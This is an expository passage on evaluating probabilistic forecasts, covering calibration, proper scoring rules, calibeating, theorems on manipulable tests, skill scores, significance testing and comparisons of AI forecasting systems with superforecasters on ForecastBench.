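A small group of forecasts can fall far from the diagonal by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, and anything from five to nine is unremarkable. With 1,000 such forecasts, the share of events that happen will nearly always be between 67% and 73%. In the worked example, 12 of the 40 events given a 20% chance happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 12 or more about 9% of the time.

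Luck also inflates the calibration error, because squared gaps cannot cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 100 forecasts would have an expected calibration error of (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.0037, almost all of the 0.004 in the example. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 100 forecasts over ten different probabilities from 5% to 95%, the expected error would be about 0.017. A small calibration error in a short track record is therefore very little evidence of miscalibration.

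Most forecasters and nearly all computer models seldom repeat a number exactly, so the evaluator has to group the forecasts into ranges, or *bins*, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows how much the choice of bins can change the diagram. It plots 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams differ drastically, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike near 25% that comes from too few cases.

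Their remedy is to choose the bins from the data, on the assumption that a higher forecast should never go with a lower chance of rain. An algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest. Wherever rain becomes less frequent as the forecast rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and calculates their combined frequency, repeating this until no such drops remain. For the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the forecast is the share of 52 simulations with rain. The algorithm merged all the centre's forecasts from 17% to 38% into one group, and rain followed 12.5% of them. It merged those from 40% to 81% into another, and rain followed 48.1% of them.

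To allow for chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes as if every stated probability were correct, redraw the diagram many times and shade the region that contains 90% of the results. A line that leaves this region is hard to attribute to chance. However, the simulation treats the days as independent or at least exchangeable, whereas two wet days from one storm provide less evidence than two wet days from separate storms.

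The merged groups also provide the three parts of the Brier score:

| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

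The simulations have the worst total score because they were poorly calibrated, but they separated wet days from dry ones better than the rainfall records did. The statistical correction removed most of the calibration error but also about a third of the resolution. With only 86 days, the smaller differences in the table could easily be luck.

For quantities, the evaluator checks where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on, which gives a flat histogram. Thorarinsdottir (2021) explains in *Forecast evaluation I* that outcomes pile up at both ends if the forecasts are too narrow and in the middle if they are too wide. A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. One of her examples is a forecaster whose forecasts are wrong every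 day, sometimes too high, sometimes too low and sometimes too wide, in proportions that make the errors cancel out.

Thorarinsdottir quotes the aim that Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery set for forecasters in 2007, "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distribution subject to calibration". *Sharpness* is how narrow the predictive distributions are, or how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can be sharp by sounding certain. When forecasts are perfectly calibrated, however, their spread equals their resolution, and the sharpest forecaster knows the most.

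If this aim were a strict rule for choosing between forecasters, it would accept one who always says 50% and reject one who alternates between 75% and 25%. Training a model on a proper score can produce the opposite result. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, point out that if no version of the model is exactly right, the best-scoring version may be miscalibrated, because being more informative improves its score more than the miscalibration worsens it. Calibration and informativeness conflict much less if someone can correct the calibration afterwards.

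### Correcting forecasts without losing what they know

The calibration error in the worked example is easy to correct once the outcomes are known. Changing every 20% forecast to 30% lowers the Brier score from 0.214 to 0.21. This removes the whole calibration error, and the refinement does not change because the same cases stay grouped together. But the correction uses the outcomes of the same forecasts it corrects, so the improved score is not out-of-sample.

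A common solution is to learn the correction from old forecasts and apply it to new ones, often with the same merging algorithm used to draw the reliability diagram. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such methods, this algorithm gives poor results if higher forecasts do not go with higher frequencies. It also relies on the forecaster's bias staying the same.

Foster and Hart found a correction that needs neither assumption. Each time the forecaster says 70%, the method replaces that forecast with the frequency of the event on all previous occasions when the forecaster said 70%. They prove that in the long run the corrected forecasts have a Brier score equal to the original forecaster's refinement, so the corrected forecasts beat the original ones by the full calibration error. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". The proof covers any sequence of outcomes, even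 one that an opponent chooses to make the method fail. For the timid rain forecaster, the method turns 75% into 100% and 25% into 0% after one day of each.

The correction can take many forecasts to improve the score, because it has to estimate each frequency from scratch. Suppose the true chances in the worked example are 30% and 70%. Over the first 100 forecasts, the corrected version has an expected score of about 0.229, worse than the original's 0.214, and it takes roughly 700 forecasts to match the original. For a forecaster with a small bias and a short track record, the correction therefore makes the expected score worse. It also cannot add knowledge. If someone always says 50%, the correction only replaces that with the frequency of rain so far.

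*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning, doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. It can be solved separately for each probability the forecaster uses. For the Brier and log scores, the total shortfall against those best choices grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. For bounded proper rules in general (those whose scores cannot become infinite), it can grow with the square root. Going from 100 forecasts to 10,000 roughly doubles the shortfall in the first case and can multiply it by ten in the second, but the shortfall per forecast shrinks towards zero in both. The total also rises with the number of different probabilities the forecaster uses, so it helps to round them.

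Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that if the calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper rule. Success at calibeating does not carry over in this way, as an example with ten forecasts shows. Anna says 20% five times, with one event, and 80% five times, with four events. Ben says 0% twice and 100% twice, correctly each time, and 50% six times, with three events. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 (lower is better). The *spherical score* divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. If the result is subtracted from 1, so that a perfect forecast scores 0, Anna has the better score, 0.1754 against 0.1757.

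The running-frequency correction still works for every proper rule whose scores change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail badly if the scores jump. Suppose a user prepares for an event whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and the outcomes alternate, starting with no event. The original forecaster always gives the same forecast, so the correction uses the event's overall frequency so far, starting at 50%. On odd days this frequency is exactly 50%, so the user prepares and nothing happens. On even days it is below 50%, so the user does not prepare and the event happens. The user is wrong every day, while someone who always prepared would be wrong half the time.

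Foster and Hart cover all bounded proper rules at once by running a separate calibration procedure for each probability the original forecaster uses. The corrected forecasts are then calibrated even if the evaluator groups the cases by both the original and the corrected probability. The method must choose some forecasts partly at random. It does not cover the log score, which is unbounded, but their earlier paper adapts the simple correction to that score.

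### When proper rules disagree

Every proper rule puts a perfect forecaster first, at least on average, but proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, as they do with Anna and Ben. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and one forecaster says 99% while another says 80%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
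| 80% | 0.100 | 0.362 |

The 99% forecast is slightly closer to the true probability and has the better Brier score, but the 80% forecast has a much better log score because it assigns a higher probability to the outcome that happens one time in ten. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves a general version of this result for yes-or-no events. If two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, they have equal expected Brier scores, but the more cautious one has the better log score and the more confident one has the better spherical score.

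Scoring rules can also disagree about forecasts of quantities. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, considers two forecasts of a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. Both have the right centre, but one is too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. If the true standard deviation is 1 degree and the forecasts give 2 degrees and half a degree, the wide forecast has the better expected log score (1.74 against 2.23, where lower is better) and the narrow one has the better expected CRPS (0.61 against 0.66).

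Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements between scoring rules are unavoidable and persist even with an infinite number of forecasts. Each rule measures distance from the truth differently, so the evaluator has to decide which errors matter.

One way to choose a scoring rule is to consider how people will use the forecasts. A farmer who covers the crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20% does not care whether the forecast is 25% or 90%. The farmer's losses form a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of threshold rules like this one. The Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds from 0 to 100%, which suits a public forecast with many unknown users. The log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, which suits users who must guard against unlikely disasters or who bet at long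 odds. Evaluators can also give extra weight to extreme events, though this creates other difficulties.

Du argues that evaluators should report the log score, whatever else they report, because for quantities it is the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Other rules can give a better score to a forecast that gave the actual outcome less probability. Suppose that in an election with three candidates, one forecaster gives the winner 50% and the other two 50% and 0%, while another forecaster gives the winner 45% and the other two 27.5% each. If the evaluator adds up the squared errors for all three candidates, the second forecaster does better, with 0.45 against 0.50, even though the first gave the winner a higher probability.

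This objection is less convincing for forecasts of quantities. If 10 millimetres of rain fall, a forecast of "either 9 or 11" gave that exact amount zero probability, so its log score is infinite, but it would have served most people well. The CRPS gives credit for being close, which Waghmare and Ziegel count among its advantages. Du's argument is stronger for elections, because there is no such distance between candidates.

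Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, so a forecaster's ranks on the two platforms are not directly comparable. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows that changing one setting can change which model ranks first, even within a single family of proper scoring rules. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the results can therefore sometimes pick the winner, just as an organiser can by deciding late what counts as a ceasefire. The remedy in both cases is to name the rule before the first forecast.

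## Whether someone who knows nothing can pass the test

Naming the test in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing one later to favour a particular forecaster, but it also tells forecasters exactly what they have to satisfy. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that when the test is calibration, someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing some forecasts at random.

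### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Suppose first that a forecaster uses a fixed formula to turn the record of past days into a probability of rain tomorrow. Anyone who knows the formula can work out each forecast in advance. Now suppose that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every day with a forecast of 30% is then wet, and every day with a forecast of 80% is dry. Whatever the formula, each probability it gives differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days that received it.

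Real weather does not behave like this, but a guarantee for every possible sequence has to cover this one. A forecaster can guard against it by choosing each day's forecast with a random draw, because even someone who knows the method and all the past weather cannot tell which number will come up. The draw has to stay secret until the weather is settled. Otherwise, as Hart (2022) notes in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, nobody can guarantee calibration. Hart credits both negative results to work by Oakes in 1985.

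### A proof from game theory

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof he found in 1995. The proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains. The rainmaker knows all past forecasts and weather, but not that day's forecast.

1. The game lasts *T* days, and the forecaster may use only *N* evenly spaced probabilities. With *N* = 10 these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster wants to minimise the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. (Hart averages the gaps themselves and not their squares.)
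2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. The forecaster could then calculate the true chance of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted probability. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2*N*), or 5 percentage points.
3. Luck causes a further error. Among *n* days with the same forecast, the number of wet days misses its expected value by at most √*n*/2 on average. The total is largest when the days are spread evenly over the *N* probabilities, and it then comes to ½√(*N*/*T*) per day. If *T* is at least *N*³, this is at most 1/(2*N*). With 1,000 days and ten probabilities, each probability gets 100 days and a typical miss of up to 5 days, or 5 points.
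4. The two errors add up to at most 1/*N*, or 10 points. So for every plan the rainmaker might have, some reply keeps the expected gap within 10 points.
5. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which each player has finitely many options and may randomise. If every plan of the opponent has a reply that achieves a certain result, then a single strategy achieves that result against all plans. So one strategy keeps the expected gap within 10 points over 1,000 days, and the forecaster can follow it without knowing the rainmaker's plan.

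The last step is valid here only because the game is finite and the players can randomise. It looks like a fallacy because the same reasoning can fail elsewhere. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after their technical report.

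The ignorant forecaster gets the same guarantee that steps 2 to 4 give to someone who knows the rainmaker's plan. The guarantee is loose over short periods, and this argument brings the gap down to 1 percentage point only after a million days, or about 2,700 years.

The proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not provide one. Foster and Hart later found a simple one, which Hart explains in his slides. For each permitted probability, the forecaster takes the days given that forecast and keeps a tally of how many were wet minus how many the forecast implied would be. If any probability has a tally of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring probabilities, the lower with a positive tally and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because the tally cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%.

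Suppose the tally is +3 at 40% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster then says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would push the tally further from zero if the forecast was 40%, and closer to zero if it was 50%. A dry day would do the reverse. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the rainmaker gains almost nothing by choosing rain or a dry day. Hart calls this "back-casting" because the forecaster picks each number to repair the past record, without any view about tomorrow.

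The forecaster needs only a little randomness, because the random choice is always between two neighbouring probabilities. No randomness is needed if the evaluator blends nearby probabilities smoothly when counting frequencies. In the place where it rains only after forecasts below 50%, a forecaster could then alternate between 49% and 51%. It would rain after every 49% forecast and never after a 51% forecast, so the blended frequency of rain would be about 50%.

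### Every test of a single forecaster

An evaluator might respond by asking for more than calibration. Suppose the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The forecasts match the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days. They fail when the evaluator checks only the days that follow two dry ones, because those days are always wet. But Foster and Vohra (2011) report in *Calibration*, a survey of the subject, that even if the evaluator uses every check a computer could run, some randomised strategy eventually satisfies all of them.

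Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them without randomising. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider one that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of an event. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass it by saying 50% on the first day, and after that 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events and 0% whenever they add up to more. This means predicting that each day will repeat the day before. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after 100 days the averages are within half a percentage point of each other. If the event is rain, and wet and dry days alternate, this forecaster passes despite being completely wrong every day after the first.

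A general theorem limits how hard a test can be to fool. In this theorem, a *process* is a rule that gives the chance of each outcome after any history, and a *true expert* is someone who states those chances. Sandroni (2003) proved the theorem in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* for tests that meet the following conditions.

- The test gives a verdict of pass or fail after a fixed number of periods.
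- It uses only the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, as Dawid's prequential principle requires.
- It passes a true expert with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whichever process generates the outcomes.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. Researchers call a test with this defect *manipulable*.

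The proof again uses a minimax theorem, with Nature as the forecaster's opponent. A forecaster who knew how Nature would choose the process could pass by announcing the true chances, since the test passes true experts. This holds even if Nature chooses between processes at random, because a lottery over processes is itself a process, with chances that the forecaster could announce. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan of Nature's, and the theorem implies that a single strategy works against all of them.

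Two later results relax the conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni drop the fixed deadline and let the evaluator use some forecasts for histories that did not occur. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, allows a verdict that depends on the whole infinite record. His theorem requires the test to be a Borel function, which includes any test that an evaluator could build by combining checks on finite stretches of the record. His counterexample for non-Borel tests depends on the axiom of choice. In both results, the strategist's chance of passing can fall below 1 − ε, but the strategist can make the shortfall as small as they like.

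| Theorem | What the test may use | When it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | Issued forecasts and outcomes | By a fixed period |
| Olszewski and Sandroni | Also forecasts for other histories, but only up to the moment of rejection | Any failure comes at a finite time, with no deadline |
| Shmaya | Issued forecasts and outcomes | Possibly only after an infinite record |

Fines do not separate the strategist from true experts either. Suppose an evaluator pays an expert $1,000 for forecasts and charges $10,000 if they fail a test that wrongly fails true experts up to 5% of the time. A true expert expects to lose at most $500 in fines, so they accept. An ignorant strategist can keep the expected fine almost as low whatever the outcomes, so they accept too. If the evaluator raises the fine to $30,000, the expected loss can reach $1,500, enough to put off both.

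### Ways around the theorem

An evaluator can demand a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as "if it rains on Monday, the chance of rain on Tuesday is 80%". The evaluator may use such forecasts even if Monday turns out dry. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that a true expert passes with probability one. Every randomised strategy is certain to fail it on some sequences of outcomes.

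Such a test breaks the prequential principle, and most forecasters could not take it, because they announce one probability at a time and have no complete theory to submit. It also provides little protection in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that, whatever test the evaluator uses, a strategist can choose any number of periods in advance, even a million, and very probably avoid failing for that long. The sequences on which a strategist fails form a large set in the topological sense, but they need not be likely. For any probability distribution over sequences, some strategy passes on a set of sequences whose probability is as close to one as the strategist wishes.

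The theorem applies to tests that must pass a true expert whatever process generates the outcomes. An evaluator who assumes something about that process can reject forecasts that do not fit the assumption. The evaluation then depends partly on a theory of the subject, and the test fails a true expert whenever the assumption is wrong.

Even the strong assumption that outcomes are exchangeable may not be enough to screen out strategists. Under this assumption, the order of outcomes carries no information, and they behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test for this case that strategists cannot manipulate, but it needs an infinite record. The evaluator can learn the coin's exact bias from that record and the forecaster's initial belief about the bias from the forecasts, then compare the two. With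 any finite record, a strategist can still pass every test that passes true experts.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto 2019) explains which assumptions make a test possible with finite records. The strategist relies mainly on announcing a mixture of processes. Someone who is unsure of a coin's bias, for example, can average over all the possibilities. The result is still an exchangeable process, so an evaluator who allows any exchangeable process has to accept it as a legitimate forecast. If the evaluator instead requires each forecaster to commit to one exact bias, the average is no longer allowed. Pomatto proves that a finite test can work if and only if some mixture of the permitted processes is very different from each of them. This condition also holds for Markov processes, such as weather in which the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on conditions today. When the condition holds, the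 evaluator can use the mixture as a benchmark and pass forecasters who gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did.

Other proposals require something extra of the expert or the evaluator. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) proposes a test in which the expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. This suits the processes that statisticians normally use, but the paper shows that it cannot work without a restriction on the processes allowed. Stewart has the evaluator start with beliefs about which processes are likely. Effective tests then generally exist, but a true expert may fail if the evaluator thought the real process improbable.

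To pass by strategy, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject has to know the test, or at least the odds that the evaluator will choose each test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy guarantees even a small chance of passing every test of the kind they study. An evaluator can therefore gain some advantage by keeping the test secret, but loses it once forecasters guess how the test will be chosen.

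The theorems also don't account for how hard a strategy is to compute. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test in which the outcomes can encode a number followed by its factors, and forecasters fail if they give a correct list of factors too low a probability. The factors are quick to check, but an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only if able to find them, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large numbers. Such a test doesn't protect against an ignorant forecaster with vastly more computing power than the evaluator.

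*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test that compares several forecasters by grouping periods according to what all of them forecast. Suppose that, over the same months, one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one forecaster must fail in the long run. A true expert passes with probability one whatever the others do. A false expert can pass only by staying close to the true expert's forecasts from some point on, and any strategy for doing so can work only for a topologically small set of processes.

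Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler test that asks which of two forecasters gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. If one of them is informed, the test identifies that forecaster with any desired reliability in a fixed, finite time. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on some days and 10% on others, with the kind of day decided as if by a fair coin toss, and one forecaster has a barometer that shows which kind of day it is. The weather record looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so a forecaster without a barometer can say 50% every day and, judged on their own, pass any test that true experts pass. But over 20 days the more likely outcome will typically happen on about 18, and the forecaster with the barometer will then have given the whole sequence about 1,600 times the probability that the other did.

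Comparing forecasters works only if one of them is informed. Foster and Vohra's survey cites a result that if none is, all of them can still pass a comparative test designed to find the one who knows the truth. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test almost never lets two false experts pass together, but it also fails some true experts.

### Passing a test and earning a good score

Given these theorems, a good calibration record is no evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the subject. A bad record is more informative. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political and economic pundits, on forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. These pundits were evidently not using Foster and Vohra's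 strategy, and anyone who relied on their numbers would have been misled.

The theorems apply to pass-or-fail verdicts, which ignore the size of successes and failures. In an example from Pomatto, the evaluator passes any forecaster who gives the observed sequence of ten days' weather a higher probability than a benchmark does. The benchmark is a fair coin, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. A strategist picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. The strategist beats the benchmark unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the chance of passing is 99.9% whatever the weather does. But a pass comes with a gain of only about 0.001 in total log score, and the log score is infinitely bad if the excluded sequence occurs, so a proper score penalises this strategy. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem with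 fund managers, who can use derivatives to produce good results for long periods while hiding a risk of large losses.

No strategy lets an ignorant forecaster match an informed one on a proper score under every process. Any forecast that differs from the true chance has a worse expected score, including one picked at random. The ignorant forecaster can match the informed one only by announcing something very close to the true chances every time, which in effect requires knowing them. The forecaster without a barometer cannot do this, because past weather does not reveal the day's chance of rain. Where the past does reveal the chances, as with a coin of constant bias, an ignorant forecaster can catch up, but only by learning the bias.

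Foster and Vohra point out that a proper score cannot show whether a single forecaster knows anything either. The best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, which the evaluator does not know. The evaluator therefore has to compare the forecaster's score with that of a rival or a baseline on the same questions. The forecasters also have to submit their forecasts before seeing one another's. Otherwise someone who knows nothing can take a rival's forecasts, correct them using Foster and Hart's "calibeating" method, and do at least as well as the rival in the long run.

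## Telling skill from luck

Evaluators usually report a comparison with a baseline as a *skill score*, which expresses the improvement as a share of the baseline's own score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who matches the baseline has 0%, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill. The forecaster in the earlier example had a Brier score of 0.214, against 0.2484 for always forecasting the overall frequency, so their skill is 1 − 0.214/0.2484, or 14%.

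The choice of baseline can change whether a forecaster appears skilled. If a prediction market had scored 0.20 on the same questions, the same forecaster would have a skill of −7% against the market. The forecaster can tell likely cases from unlikely ones, but anyone who can look up the market price would do better to use that. When a quantity changes slowly, its last value is a hard baseline to beat. A forecast of next month's unemployment rate can be much more accurate than a fifty-year average and still be less accurate than repeating this month's figure.

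### Testing a difference in scores

A skill of 14% over a hundred questions could be luck. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each question, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

test statistic = average difference ÷ √(*V*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *V* is the variance of the differences. If the two forecasters are equally accurate in the long run, the statistic falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the forecasters are equally accurate.

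When forecasts follow one another in time, *V* must also include the covariances between neighbouring differences, which makes it larger. If economists each quarter forecast growth a year ahead, one unexpected recession causes errors in about four forecasts in a row, and these are not four independent mistakes.

The test is more powerful because it pairs the two forecasters' scores on each question. Scores vary mainly because some questions are harder than others, and surprising outcomes hurt everyone's scores, so taking the difference on each question removes much of the variation. Suppose each forecaster's Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.25 from question to question, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92. The differences then have a standard deviation of only 0.10. If the forecasters had answered separate sets of questions, the figure would be 0.35, and the evaluator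 would need more than twelve times as many questions for the same precision.

Even with pairing, the numbers are large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 / 0.01)² = 28² = 784 questions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

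The evaluator needs more questions when the questions are related. If they come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average difference rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the evaluator needs about 2,200 questions.

Elections show how few independent cases a record can contain. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, people picked out for top accuracy in a forecasting tournament. The day after the American elections of November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. (The figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting continued. A Republican win would have widened the gap.)

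Iowa alone accounted for about two fifths of that lead. The superforecasters gave the Democrat there a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Much of the rest came from Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were also more confident in Democrats who won. A national swing moves all such races together, so the superforecasters could have gained most of their lead from one correct guess about the national mood. If every pair of the 16 races had a correlation of 0.2, together they would provide about as much evidence as four independent races.

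### The best of many records

Suppose 1,000 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Judged alone, a perfect record has a p-value of about 0.001, but the person who achieved it will on average get only five of the next ten tosses right.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting start-up who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. On fair bets, the chance of such a gain is at most about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. The gain would be strong evidence of skill if the trader had been chosen in advance. But people whose systems lost the $35 had little reason to tell a blogger. If a few hundred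 thousand people without any skill bet that boldly, several could make as much. Alexander believes the founder, and he may be right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many others tried.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 coin-callers the threshold becomes 0.005%, so a caller needs to get 15 tosses in a row right to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it also misses many people with real skill.

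Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient rule in 1995, which allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share of all discoveries to 5%. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. The largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold counts as a discovery, and so does every smaller one. If 100 of 1,000 forecasters have p-values below 0.005, all 100 count as discoveries.

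Correcting for multiple tests matters just as much when someone looks for the reasons behind good forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus surveyed the makers of forecasting bots and tested whether 33 features of their answers were related to the bots' performance. *FutureEval spring results*, its analysis of the early 2026 season, reports that four features had p-values below 0.05. One or two would be expected by luck alone, and none of the four remained significant after correction.

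Testing a single record repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good forecasters at ten evenly spaced moments as results come in, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If the evaluator keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Tests based on betting avoid this problem. In the earlier example, one weather forecaster says 50% every day, while a rival has a barometer that justifies giving one outcome 90%. The rival starts with $1 and each day multiplies it by the probability the rival gave to what happened, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. The money grows by a factor of 1.8 when the rival's favoured outcome happens and shrinks to a fifth when it does not. If the forecaster's 50% is right, these two factors average 1, so the bet is fair.

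The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. (The same theorem gives the 1 in 57,000 for the founder's fortune.) The evaluator can therefore check every day and reject the forecaster's probabilities as soon as the rival has $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Six correct calls in a row are enough to pass $20, since 1.8⁶ is about 34.

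This procedure tests whether one forecaster's probabilities are right, which is a stronger claim than that two forecasters are equally good. The statisticians Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas extended the idea to the average difference between two forecasters' scores. Their intervals stay valid at every moment but are wider than ordinary ones.

### How much skill lasts

Luck does not carry over to new questions, so an evaluator can also check whether the same people do well again. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran. It competed in a tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away.

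Each year the Good Judgment Project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them into teams for the following year. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If results had been pure luck, only about 2% would have done so. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

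The correlation also gives a rough idea of how far top forecasters should fall back toward the average. If skill is stable and luck is independent from year to year, about 65% of the variation in one year's scores comes from skill. The top 2% of a bell curve average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The next year they should be about 1.6 above it, still better than about 94% of the field.

On the same assumptions, only about 27% of them would be in the top 2% again. The reported 70% is much higher, probably partly because it reflects the benefits of teamwork as well as lasting skill. Superforecasters worked together on special forums in their second year, and the project found that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The correlation of 0.65 is better evidence of persistence because it does not depend on the results of a small top group. It applies to questions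 of the same kind over a year or so.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Comparisons of AI systems with superforecasters raise all these problems at once. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts before the outcomes are known, so it avoids the leaks that affect backtests. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, which the organisers call "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

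*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

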